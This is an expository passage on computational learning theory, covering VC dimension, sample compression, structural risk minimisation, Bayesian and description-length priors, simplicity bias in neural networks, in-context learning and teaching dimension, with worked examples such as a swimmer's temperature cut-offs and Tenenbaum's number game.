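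- **Cut-offs have dimension 1.** A cut-off can put any single temperature on either side. With two temperatures, no cut-off makes the cooler one "warm enough" and the warmer one "too cold".
- **Intervals have dimension 2.** An interval can include both of two points, either one or neither. With three points, it can't include the outer two and leave out the middle one.
- **Upright rectangles have dimension 4.** They shatter four points arranged as a diamond, one each at the top, bottom, left and right. With any five points, we can pick a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest. A rectangle that includes these also includes every other point, so no rectangle leaves out just the rest.

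Upright rectangles don't shatter every set of four points. If the points are the corners of an upright square, any upright rectangle that includes two opposite corners also includes the other two. One shattered set of four is enough for the dimension to be 4.

Conjunctions over ten features can shatter a set of ten messages. If each message lacks exactly one feature, and no two lack the same one, a conjunction can exclude any subset and accept the rest by requiring the features that the excluded messages lack. The VC dimension is therefore at least 10. It is at most 15, because sixteen messages have 65,536 possible labellings and there are only 59,050 concepts.

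An infinite class can have a small dimension, but not every infinite class does, even when a single number specifies each concept. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* gives the example of sine functions, where a number α defines the concept "all x for which sin(αx) is positive". Because α can be large, the wave can oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on suitably chosen points.

Any labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 can be produced by setting α to π times a sum. The sum starts at 1, and we add 10 if the first label is "no", 100 if the second is "no" and 1,000 if the third is "no". For the labels no, yes, no, this gives α = 1,011π, so the three angles are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Subtracting multiples of 2π, which doesn't change the sine, leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative, as the labels require. The same method extends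 to 0.0001 and smaller powers of ten. The class therefore shatters sets of every finite size, and its VC dimension is infinite.

Cut-offs and sine concepts each have one real parameter, so the two classes contain equally many concepts. They differ in how many ways they can label a finite set of points.

### Why labellings are what count

In the argument for finite classes, we added up the bad concepts' chances of fitting the sample. For cut-offs, that sum counts the same event repeatedly, because cut-offs of 20.1 and 20.2 degrees either both fit or both fail to fit any sample with no temperature between them. Counting each labelling of the sample once would avoid this repetition, but two concepts that agree on a sample can still differ on new cases.

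The standard proof, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, deals with this by using a hypothetical second sample. Suppose the swimmer draws 300 temperatures to learn from and another 300 as a test. A bad cut-off has an error above 10%, so we expect it to make more than 30 mistakes on the test, and it will almost certainly make at least 15. So if some bad cut-off fits the learning sample perfectly, there should nearly always be a cut-off with no mistakes on the first 300 temperatures and at least 15 on the second 300.

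We can bound how often that happens by pairing each learning temperature with a test temperature and tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether they swap places. The swaps don't change the probabilities, because all the temperatures were drawn from the same distribution. If a labelling of the 600 temperatures contains at least 15 mistakes, they all land in the test only if at least 15 coins fall the right way, which has a probability of at most 1/2¹⁵, or 1/32,768. Cut-offs can label 600 temperatures in 601 ways, so the chance that at least one labelling has 15 or more mistakes, all in the test, is at most 601/32,768, or about 1.8%. Even if bad cut-offs made at least 15 test mistakes only half the time, the chance that one fits all the learning examples would be below 4%.

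This argument needs 300 examples where the strips needed at most 36, but the only fact it uses about cut-offs is the number 601, so it works for any class whose growth function rises slowly enough. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class with VC dimension d can label m points in at most (m + 1)ᵈ ways. A more exact form of the lemma limits rectangles to about 4.1 million labellings of 100 points, out of about 10³⁰ possible ones. In the swimmer's case, every 20 extra examples require one more coin to fall the right way, which halves the probability. The number of labellings grows no faster than a fixed power of m, so the repeated halving eventually outweighs that growth. A finite VC dimension therefore guarantees that some finite sample is large enough.

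The converse follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies to any class whose VC dimension is at least 2m. If the dimension is infinite, that covers every sample size m, so no number of examples is enough. Apart from a technical condition on uncountable domains, a class of yes-or-no concepts is therefore PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. (This equivalence doesn't carry over unchanged to unlimited numbers of labels.)

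Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, credit the theorem to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, who built on Vapnik and Chervonenkis. In Moran and Yehudayoff's version, the number of examples needed is at most a constant times (d log(2/ε) + log(2/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension, ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding that error. For fixed ε and δ, this bound grows linearly with d.

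Some classes can be identified exactly but not PAC learned, and others can be PAC learned but not identified exactly. The class of all finite sets of whole numbers is of the first kind. It is countable, so, by Yang and colleagues' result, some learner eventually settles on the target if every number appears with its label. But the class shatters every finite set of numbers, so no sample size is enough for PAC learning. The swimmer's cut-offs are of the second kind. There are too many of them for exact identification, but 29 examples are enough for an approximate answer.

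### Rebuilding a concept from a few examples

The learner that guessed the coolest "warm enough" temperature could have discarded every other example without changing its answer. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth turned this observation into a general theory in 1986. In a *sample compression scheme*, one procedure keeps at most a fixed number of the labelled examples, however large the sample, and may add a short string of extra bits. A second procedure uses only what the first one kept to produce a concept that fits every label in the original sample.

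*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that four examples are enough for upright rectangles. For the plant, the scheme keeps the coldest, warmest, driest and dampest conditions in which it did well. The smallest rectangle around these four contains all the other positive examples. It also lies inside the true rectangle, so it excludes the negative ones.

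Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any class with such a scheme is PAC learnable. For cut-offs, the scheme keeps one example, or none if there are no positives, so it can build at most m + 1 different concepts from m examples. The concept built from, say, the seventh example can be tested fairly on the other m − 1, because they had no part in building it. If its error is above 10%, it labels all of them correctly with probability below 0.9ᵐ⁻¹. Adding this bound over the m + 1 possible concepts shows that the chance of any concept with error above 10% passing its test is below 5% once m reaches 70.

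The same calculation works for any class with a scheme, and for simple shapes it comes fairly close to the argument with strips.

| Class | VC dimension | Examples kept | Sample needed, by strips | Sample needed, by compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs | 1 | 1 | 29 | 70 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 | 72 | 114 |
| Upright rectangles | 4 | 4 | 174 | 205 |

In all three classes, the number of examples kept equals the VC dimension. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class with a finite VC dimension has a scheme of some fixed size. For decades, the best general schemes kept a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the sample size.

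Moran and Yehudayoff answered the question by proving that a class with VC dimension d has a scheme of size at most 2 raised to a constant times d. Their scheme reconstructs a majority vote of several concepts instead of a single concept from the class. For any weighting of the sample points, a PAC learner given some small group of the sample's examples outputs a concept that is correct on at least two thirds of the weight. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, then implies that such concepts can be weighted so that, at every sample point, the correct ones hold at least two thirds of the total weight. Some short list of concepts drawn from this mixture still has a correct majority at every sample point. The scheme keeps the examples that produced each concept on the list and records which examples belong together.

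The length of that list depends on the *dual* VC dimension, which is defined by swapping the roles of points and concepts. The dual dimension can be exponentially larger than d, so the bound is exponential.

### Is a linear number of examples enough?

Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that every class has a compression scheme whose size is at most a constant times d. They had already built schemes of size d for *maximum* classes, which contain as many concepts as the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma allows. They suggested fitting every other class inside a maximum class of similar dimension. *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* (2026) lists families for which this works, but also reports that Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues showed it fails for some classes, which fit only inside maximum classes of exponentially larger dimension.

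Chase (2022), in *Optimally compressing VC classes*, claimed to settle the conjecture with a scheme of size d, but replaced the paper with an empty file the next day. That December, Mansouri and Zilles (2022), in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic*, claimed a bound proportional to d², and the paper was removed within four days. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions*, treated the conjecture as unresolved. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) proposes a scheme for finite classes, but only for samples that label the whole domain, whereas the conjecture also covers smaller samples.

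In November 2026, Cai and colleagues reduced the general bound from exponential in d to a constant times d² log² d. They fix an order on the class in advance. They use most of the examples they keep only as points, ignoring the labels. Concepts that label these points the same way form a group, and the first concept in each group gets a vote. The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma limits the number of groups, and so the number of votes. A smaller set of examples, kept with their labels, determines the weight of each vote.

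According to Cai and colleagues, a system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints, at a cost of about $344. The system's first scheme had size roughly d¹⁶, which it improved in several steps. The human authors simplified the proof and take responsibility for it. Given the earlier withdrawals, a result this new deserves some caution until others have checked it.

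The linear conjecture remains open. Some classes, such as the class of all sets of at most d whole numbers, need at least d labelled examples, but nobody has found a class that needs more than d. The new bound is also too large to be practical. For d = 1, the constants in the proof give a bound of around two billion kept examples, while the swimmer's cut-offs need one.

### The price of a small class

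All the sample sizes so far depend on the target being in the class. Suppose the target in the eight-object world is "rue" (red and round, or blue and square), the learner considers only conjunctions of size, colour and shape, and all eight objects are equally common. Its best hypotheses are "red and round" and "blue and square", and each mislabels two of the eight objects, so its error never falls below 25%, however many examples it sees.

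*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* divides a learner's error into two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best concept in the class, which is 25% here. The *estimation error* is how much worse the learner's choice is. More examples reduce only the estimation error. If the learner picks the concept that makes the fewest mistakes on its sample, this error probably stays below a bound proportional to √((d + ln(1/δ))/m), so halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

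A learner with a small class can at least tell when no concept in the class fits well. When the VC dimension is finite and the sample is large, every concept's error on the sample is probably close to its error on new cases. The learner in the eight-object world would find that even its best conjunction mislabelled about a quarter of the sample, and could conclude that it needed a different class. A learner that admits every concept can't detect failure this way, because some concept always fits a correctly labelled sample perfectly.

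The learner can't tell which class to try next from its mistakes, though, or from the VC dimension. The conjunctions that use rue and bled include the target, but the theory gives no reason to prefer them to the ones that use colour. Swapping the red squares with the blue squares of the same size turns either class into the other, so the two have the same number of concepts, the same growth function and the same VC dimension. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* counts it as a strength of VC dimension that it doesn't depend on how we describe the concepts, but this is also why VC dimension can't be used to separate green from grue.

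The guarantees hold only if the learner fixes its class before it sees the sample. Otherwise it could wait for the labels, choose any concept that fits them and declare a class containing only that concept. The finite-class formula would then give a sample size of just 30, whatever the concept was. This is a reason to reject the class of cubics that Ebtekar and colleagues built around three known points. But someone who had chosen those cubics in advance would have the same guarantee as someone who had chosen straight lines.

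We can't choose a class just by preferring small ones either. The smallest class contains a single concept, so it has a VC dimension of 0 and leaves nothing to learn. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* describes a camera system that recognises seabass in photographs from the object's size and the picture's brightness. Learning a straight boundary between "seabass" and "not seabass" takes fewer examples than learning a quadratic one, while the class of all polynomial boundaries has an infinite VC dimension and no PAC guarantee. But if the true boundary is strongly curved, every straight line will misclassify many fish. Someone has to judge, from what they know about fish and cameras, how much curvature to allow. They can use the data to help decide by arranging the classes in a series and penalising the richer ones, a method called *structural risk minimisation*, but they must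 still choose the series.

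## How a learner ranks the concepts that fit

A learner can favour straight boundaries over curved ones through a *restriction*, which leaves the curved ones out of its class, or a *preference*, which keeps them but uses one only when the straight ones fit badly. A restriction is permanent, so in the eight-object world, a learner that considers only conjunctions of size, colour and shape can never learn "rue". A learner that considers all 256 concepts but tries those conjunctions first also picks a conjunction if one fits. If it then sees a blue square labelled "yes", no conjunction fits both that example and the two original ones, so it moves on to other concepts, including "rue".

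Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias* and argues that restrictions are unnecessary. He fitted data with polynomials of degree 2, of degree 15, and of degree 15 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalised polynomial is straight too, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. On three problems of different complexity, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two at every sample size he tried.

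### Penalties for richer classes

*Structural risk minimisation* turns a series of classes into a ranking. Each class in the series has a finite VC dimension, and the learner gives class n a weight w(n), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. For every concept, the learner takes the fraction of the sample that the concept mislabels and adds a penalty for the class it comes from. It then picks the concept with the lowest total. Apart from a constant multiplier, the penalty is

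√((dₙ + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where dₙ is the VC dimension of class n, m is the number of examples and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* includes a series of polynomial boundaries of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The seabass camera takes two measurements from each photograph, so the first three classes have VC dimensions of 3, 6 and 10. With δ = 0.05, 1,000 photographs and a multiplier of 1, the penalties are about 0.082, 0.102 and 0.123. The learner will therefore choose a quadratic boundary over the best straight line only if it makes at least 21 fewer mistakes. With 100,000 photographs, the penalties are a tenth as large, so the quadratic boundary only has to reduce mistakes by just over 0.2% of the sample.

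No single sample size is enough for all polynomial boundaries at once, but structural risk minimisation gives each boundary its own guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every boundary's error on new cases is at most its error on the sample plus its penalty.

If we can list the concepts, we can also weight them one by one. Let P(h) be the weight of concept h. The argument for finite classes gave every concept an equal share of the failure probability δ. If we give concept h the share P(h)δ instead, the same argument shows how many examples h must fit before we can trust its error to be at most ε:

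m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the spam filter with ten features needed 140 examples when it considered only the 59,050 conjunctions, and 7,128 when it considered all 2¹⁰²⁴ concepts. It can instead consider all the concepts but divide half the weight equally among the conjunctions and the other half equally among the rest. If the target is a conjunction, the filter will then find one that fits, and 147 examples are enough, only seven more than when it considered conjunctions alone. Otherwise, it may need about 7,135.

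The formula would reduce the number of examples needed by the same amount for any 59,050 concepts that we chose before seeing the sample. If we had picked them at random, 147 examples would be enough when the target was one of them, and nearly all conjunctions would need about 7,135.

### Weights as probabilities

Bayesian learners treat the weights as probabilities. The *prior*, P(h), is the probability the learner assigns to concept h before seeing any examples. The *likelihood*, P(X | h), is the probability of getting the examples X if h is the target. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each concept and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. To label a new case, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the concepts that include it.

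Suppose a learner in the eight-object world thinks there is an even chance that only colour matters. It divides half of its prior probability equally among the four concepts that depend only on colour ("red", "blue", "every object" and the empty concept) and the other half equally among all 256 concepts. After "large red round: yes" and "large blue round: no", it assigns a 75% probability to the large red square object being in the concept. If the target is "red", its confidence in the correct label for an unseen object rises to 90% after four labels and 97% after six. With a uniform prior, its confidence would stay at 50%, as in Mitchell's tied vote.

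In this setting, labels can rule out concepts but don't change the ranking of those that remain. Someone else picks the objects, so every concept that fits gives the observed labels a likelihood of 1. This learner initially considers "red" 65 times as probable as "rue", and still does after seeing all four round objects.

### The number game

Examples can change the odds between two concepts that both fit if the target concept determines which examples the learner gets. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum devised the *number game*, in which a hidden concept covers some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few numbers that belong to the concept, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judges which other numbers belong.

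If the examples are random draws from a concept with N members, each draw has probability 1/N, so n draws have a likelihood of 1/Nⁿ. Each example that fits a smaller concept therefore raises its likelihood relative to that of a larger one. This is called the *size principle*. The table compares the likelihood of several concepts with that of "even numbers". Its powers of two start at 2.

| Concept | Members | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
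|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Numbers from 2 to 64 | 63 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 8.3 | about 4,800 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 12.5 | about 24,400 |

After four examples, the odds favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, because four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two. But the same rule favours "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two" by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1, and favours a concept containing only the four examples over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. A learner that used likelihood alone would always choose the concept containing only the examples, and would reject every new number.

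Only the prior can prevent this. Suppose a learner considers just three concepts, and initially judges "even numbers" ten times as probable as "powers of two" and ten thousand times as probable as "powers of two except 32". After seeing 16, it gives the number 10 a 55% chance of belonging to the concept. After all four examples, it gives 10 a 0.2% chance and 32 a 99.8% chance.

People's judgements change in much the same way. In Tenenbaum's experiments, people who had seen only 16 thought many numbers might belong, including other even numbers, other powers of two and numbers close to 16. Those who had seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 accepted the remaining powers of two and rejected almost everything else. Those who had seen 16, 23, 19 and 20 accepted numbers near the examples, and were less sure the further away a number was.

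The Bayesian model in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) covers both patterns by including rules, such as even numbers, primes and multiples of a given number, as well as all the intervals between 1 and 100, such as 16 to 23. The model explains how a few examples can move a person from one of these concepts to another, but the researchers supplied the list of concepts and the prior.

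The size principle also depends on how the examples arose. If the player had picked 16, 8, 2 and 64 and asked about each, the four yes answers would have a likelihood of 1 under every concept in the table, so they would not favour "powers of two" over "even numbers".

### Short descriptions

A prior over infinitely many listed concepts can't give them all equal weight, so whoever chooses the prior has to decide which get more. A common proposal is to favour concepts with short descriptions. We can write a concept as a computer program that answers yes or no for every member of the domain. The concept's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and the concept gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. This is the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

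In any ordinary programming language, "powers of two except 32" needs a longer program than "powers of two", because it has to include the exception. If the exception takes ten extra bits, the prior odds against "powers of two except 32" are about 1,000 to 1, which easily outweighs the 2 to 1 odds in its favour from the size principle.

Ray Solomonoff proposed *Solomonoff induction* in 1964. It predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, such as the labels of the whole numbers in order, by averaging the predictions of all programs, with more weight on the shorter ones. We can score a predictor by its *log loss*, which is log₂(1/q) bits if it gave probability q to the digit that came next. The loss is 0 if the predictor was certain of that digit and 1 bit if it gave 0 and 1 equal probability.

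If a program of weight w gives a sequence probability p, the average gives it at least wp. The average's total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the program's, however long the sequence is. If a program with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ labels every number correctly, Solomonoff induction loses at most 20 bits, so it can give the correct label a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. No one has to identify the correct program in advance.

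No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will ever produce its next digit. By Putnam's argument, no computable substitute can have the same guarantee.

### A change of language

The length of a description depends on the language. Suppose one programming language has commands for red and blue, so that "red" takes 5 bits and "rue" takes 11. A second language has commands for rue and bled instead, so that "rue" takes 5 bits and "red" takes 11. A learner that uses the first language treats "red" as 2⁶ = 64 times as probable as "rue", while a learner that uses the second treats it as 1/64 as probable. Both learners prefer the shorter description, but no number of round objects will make them agree.

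Defenders of description length reply that switching languages changes a concept's length by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This fixed difference matters less as the sequence grows, but with a small sample it can determine the whole ranking. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that a suitable choice of language can produce any distribution of weights over sequences of a given finite length. They add that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, since we can always give the more probable concepts shorter codes.

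Ebtekar and colleagues therefore rank predictors by *accessibility* instead of absolute simplicity. A predictor's accessibility is how short the instructions for producing it can be, given the information the learner already has. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone who has never come across the play needs the whole text, or a compressed version. Someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line command to download it, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

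A learner's *information vantage point* is everything it already has. Formally, it is a computer that can look things up in a store of data, q. The store can contain any programming languages the learner knows, so the learner doesn't have to commit to one of them.

This gives them an answer to their puzzle about the 19 numbers. From our vantage point, we can easily write a method that settles on f(x) = x after one example. We can't pick out x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) until we have seen all three examples, because its description contains them, which is why the function looks tailored to them.

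Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction with access to q. It compares this learner's log loss on any sequence x with the loss of a rival predictor whose code is p:

loss with q − loss of rival ≤ I(p : x), given q, plus a constant

I(p : x) is how many bits shorter a learner that already has q could make its description of x if it also had the rival's code. A program that contains next year's football results will predict them far better than Solomonoff induction can, but only because the results are in its code. Adding a billion random digits unrelated to x would make a program longer without giving it this advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no short program can create information about x, even using random numbers. So nobody starting from the same information has a way to write a predictor that does much better than Solomonoff induction.

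Accessibility, like Goodman's entrenchment, depends on a learner's history, and the theorem holds equally for a learner that finds "rue" more accessible than "red". So the theorem doesn't show that the accessible concept is the correct one, and Ebtekar and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The theorem does limit how much a learner loses by starting with the wrong concept. If "red" is only a few bits less accessible than "rue", a learner that began with "rue" would lose only a few bits before the labels corrected it. But the theorem assumes that the learner sees the correct label after every prediction. A learner that has to label all the squares before getting any feedback could get every one wrong.

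Rathmanner and Hutter have described Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for inductive reasoning, but several philosophers, including Daniel Herrmann and Tom Sterkenburg, dispute this. One major issue is its dependence on language. Another is that real learners have limited time, while the theorem's learner can run its programs forever. Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyse the trade-off between computing time and number of examples, so their standard is little help in deciding how a learner with limited time and computing power should rank concepts.

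### Networks that can fit random labels

A *neural network* computes its answers from a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and training changes them until the answers match the labels. Many networks have far more parameters than training examples, so a huge number of settings fit the examples perfectly. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on a standard collection of small photographs after replacing each training picture's label with a random one. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, though they naturally failed on new pictures. When trained with the real labels, the same networks did well on both the training pictures and new ones.

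The networks' success on real photographs can't come from training being limited to a small class of functions, because such a class could not have fitted the random labels. Their success also didn't depend on the penalties that engineers usually add to discourage complicated solutions, since the networks did only slightly worse without them. Similarly, Wilson found that a *regularised* polynomial (one with penalties) of degree 150 could fit pure noise perfectly and still describe structured data reasonably well. Something in the training process seems to select among all the functions that fit, as *Deep learning* (2021) suggests.

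Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the ranking directly on the domain of all 128 strings of seven 0s and 1s, which has 2¹²⁸ concepts, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which concept the network computed each time. They estimated each concept's complexity by listing its 128 labels in order and using a standard compression method to approximate the length of the shortest description of the list. Simple concepts turned up far more often than complex ones.

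They then compared two versions of the network, one of which had a weaker preference because its random starting parameters were spread more widely. They trained both until each fitted 64 of the 128 labels, which left 2⁶⁴ concepts that fit, and tested them on the other 64. The network with the stronger preference made significantly fewer mistakes when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the concepts that fit did no better than chance.

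Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest concepts about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. That wasn't enough, because each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of concepts. In the network that did well, each extra bit also roughly halved the probability of an individual concept, so simple and complex concepts had about the same total probability. If the preference is even a little weaker, complex concepts have most of the total probability because there are so many more of them.

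Mingard and colleagues also turned the preference into a restriction by discarding every result above a complexity limit. As they raised the limit past the target's complexity, the random learner's error grew steadily. The error of the network with the strong preference hardly changed, because the network seldom produced complex concepts even when the limit allowed them. This is good evidence for Wilson's view that a learner with the right preference gains little from a restriction.

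The trained networks also learned concepts at roughly the rates that Mingard and colleagues had predicted from networks with randomly set parameters. Most of the preference on this domain must therefore come from how a network's parameters determine its function, not from the training procedure.

The evidence from photographs and handwritten digits is less direct, because these domains are too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues argue instead from the similarity to the small domain. A wider spread of starting parameters increased the error for photographs and digits too, and the gap between the networks shrank when they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels. They also could not make the preference much stronger than it normally is.

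If a trained network fits its examples and its parameters compress into a small file, the formula with weighted concepts gives an upper limit on its error on new cases. Wilson cites a calculation of this type for a network with millions of parameters. It gives an error of at most 16.6%, with 95% probability, on the photographs that Zhang and colleagues used, whereas guessing among the ten categories would be wrong 90% of the time. He also cites findings that larger networks often compress into smaller files after training than smaller networks do.

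### What a simplicity bias assumes

Sterkenburg and colleagues allow that networks may have such a preference, but deny that it explains why networks succeed. In the theory of VC dimension, "simple" describes a class of concepts, and a theorem links low dimension to a small gap between a concept's error on the sample and its error on new cases. Individual concepts in a simple class can still look arbitrarily complicated. The newer explanations apply "simple" to single functions, for example because they are smooth or have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to good predictions in the same way, and which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

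They conclude that "networks generalise because they prefer simple functions" contains the substantive assumption that the functions worth learning are those a network ranks as simple. In their view, the name "Occam's razor" makes this assumption look like a general principle of good method.

Wilson could point to the bound for compressed networks, which is a theorem about individual functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only when the function that fits the data also has a high weight in the prior, which depends on the problem. Their reply seems right. Once training produces a small file that fits the examples, the guarantee holds without assuming that the world is simple, but it doesn't explain why a small file could fit real photographs when none could fit random labels. Mingard and colleagues also attribute the success of networks to both structure in the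 data and the networks' preference for simple functions.

One defence of the assumption is that the world is simple, which Sterkenburg and colleagues find hard to believe in general. If our evidence that the world is simple is that machine learning works, we can't then use that simplicity to explain why machine learning works. They also consider whether people put some of the simplicity into the data. Choosing what to photograph, which categories to use and which pictures to keep may leave patterns that a network can find. How much this explains will vary, since nobody designed the language on the internet to suit a learning algorithm.

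For some problems, a concept's simplicity may be a reason to distrust it. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem that has defeated engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. If a very small network appears to solve such a problem, it has probably found a superficial feature that works only in the training data. The paper therefore uses small networks to detect such features, so that a larger network can avoid relying on them. This distrust of simple solutions is based on knowledge about the problem, such as how long evolution took to produce animals that can see.

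### Examples in a prompt

Engineers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. This stage is called *pretraining*. A user can then put a few labelled examples into a prompt, followed by an unlabelled case, and the model will usually label it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The model's parameters don't change as it does this, so whatever makes it choose one rule over another that also fits the examples must come from pretraining or from the structure of the network.

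*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) explains why pretraining might produce a preference for simple rules. If a sender and receiver both predict each piece of a sequence from the pieces already sent, better predictions mean fewer bits to send. A learner that considers overly complicated rules needs more examples before it predicts well, and one whose rule is too simple keeps making mistakes, so both make the message longer. The paper shows that the quantity pretraining reduces is the length of such a message, so pretraining favours rules that fit well and are simple enough to learn quickly.

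*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested this with deliberately ambiguous examples. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained on tasks from categories of different complexity. Some of the tasks were Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous ones. Any chain that uses one previous symbol can also be written as a chain that uses two, so a sequence from the simpler chain fits both categories. The transformers consistently chose the simplest category that fit the data. GPT-4, an ordinary pretrained language model, showed a similar preference on tasks with yes-or-no rules.

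The researchers explain the result with Bayes' rule, as with the learner that gave even odds to "only colour matters". A richer category spreads its probability over more patterns, so each pattern gets less. A simple pattern is therefore more probable under the simpler category, and Bayes' rule favours that category even though the richer one could also have produced the pattern. The transformers' preference suited these tasks because the researchers had trained them on a mixture of simple and complex ones.

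Pretraining can't be the only source of the ranking, because a learner must already have some bias to learn another from earlier tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point about a network that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on the output of randomly generated programs to approximate Solomonoff induction on the examples it was given. The training data alone can't explain why the network did well on sequences it had never seen.

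The ranking matters most when several rules fit the examples in a prompt. For example, "2 becomes 4" fits "double it", "add two" and "square it", while "3 becomes 6" fits only the first of these. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports an experiment comparing these two kinds of example. For each of two tasks, the researchers wrote ten ambiguous examples, which several plausible rules could explain, and ten identifying examples, which pointed much more clearly to one rule. They then gave language models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters two, four or eight examples drawn at random from one set, and asked them to answer a new case. They built 100 prompts of each kind for every random seed and kept the wording and the range of test cases the same.

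On both tasks, the models were more accurate with the identifying examples. The gap generally widened as the number of examples grew, so extra examples helped more when they ruled out rival rules. The models had the same pretrained preferences under both conditions, so the difference came from the choice of examples. Accuracy alone doesn't show which rule a model followed when it was wrong, or whether it followed any single rule.

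## Choosing examples that single out one concept

The identifying examples in that experiment helped because they left fewer plausible rules. A teacher who knows which concepts the learner considers can try to leave only one. A sample that leaves only one concept is a *teaching set* for that concept. The *teaching dimension* of a concept is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the largest of these sizes.

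Suppose the learner in the eight-object world considers the 28 conjunctions of size, colour and shape. Three examples teach "red":

- large red round: yes
- small red square: yes
- large blue round: no

The two positive examples have only their colour in common, so the only conjunctions that include both are "red" and "every object". The negative example rules out "every object". Two examples can't single out "red", because a narrower conjunction always fits too if there are fewer than two positive examples, and "every object" fits if there is no negative example.

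Specifying "large, red and round" takes four examples: the object itself and three negative ones that each differ from it in one attribute. Specifying the empty concept requires all eight objects to be labelled, because if one were left out, the conjunction containing only that object would fit too. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore 8, although no other concept takes more than four examples.

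### Infinite classes and the empty set

An infinite class can have a small teaching dimension. If each concept contains every whole number at or above some cut-off k, which can be negative, then the two examples "k − 1: no" and "k: yes" single out any concept in the class, because there is no whole number between k − 1 and k. But there is always another temperature between any two of the swimmer's temperatures, so none of those cut-offs has a finite teaching set.

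Adding a single concept can also make the teaching dimension infinite. If we add the concept that contains every whole number, the teacher can show only positive examples of it, and any cut-off below the lowest example also fits them.

At the other extreme, a class that contains every subset of n things has a teaching dimension of n. The teacher has to label everything because, by Mitchell's pairing, if one thing is left unlabelled, two concepts that differ on it still fit the other labels.

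*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) gives an example in which one concept is much harder to teach than the rest. The domain has m members, and the class contains the empty concept and every concept with exactly one member. One positive example teaches any of the one-member concepts. The empty concept needs all m labels, because after m − 1 negative examples the remaining member could still belong to the concept. If the domain is the whole numbers, no finite sample teaches the empty concept.

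Yet no concept in this class contains two numbers, so its VC dimension is only 1, and a fairly small random sample is enough to get the target approximately right.

### Agreeing on a preference

A learner can still identify the empty concept if it ranks that concept first. In *preference-based teaching*, the teacher and learner agree in advance on a preference ranking of the concepts in the class, and the learner chooses the concept it most prefers among those that fit the examples. The teacher then only has to rule out the other concepts that the learner does not rank below the target.

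If the teacher and learner agree to prefer the empty concept whenever it fits the examples, the teacher can convey it with no examples at all. The example "7: yes" conveys the concept containing only 7, because the empty concept no longer fits. With this agreement, each concept in the class needs at most one example, whereas without it the class had no finite teaching dimension.

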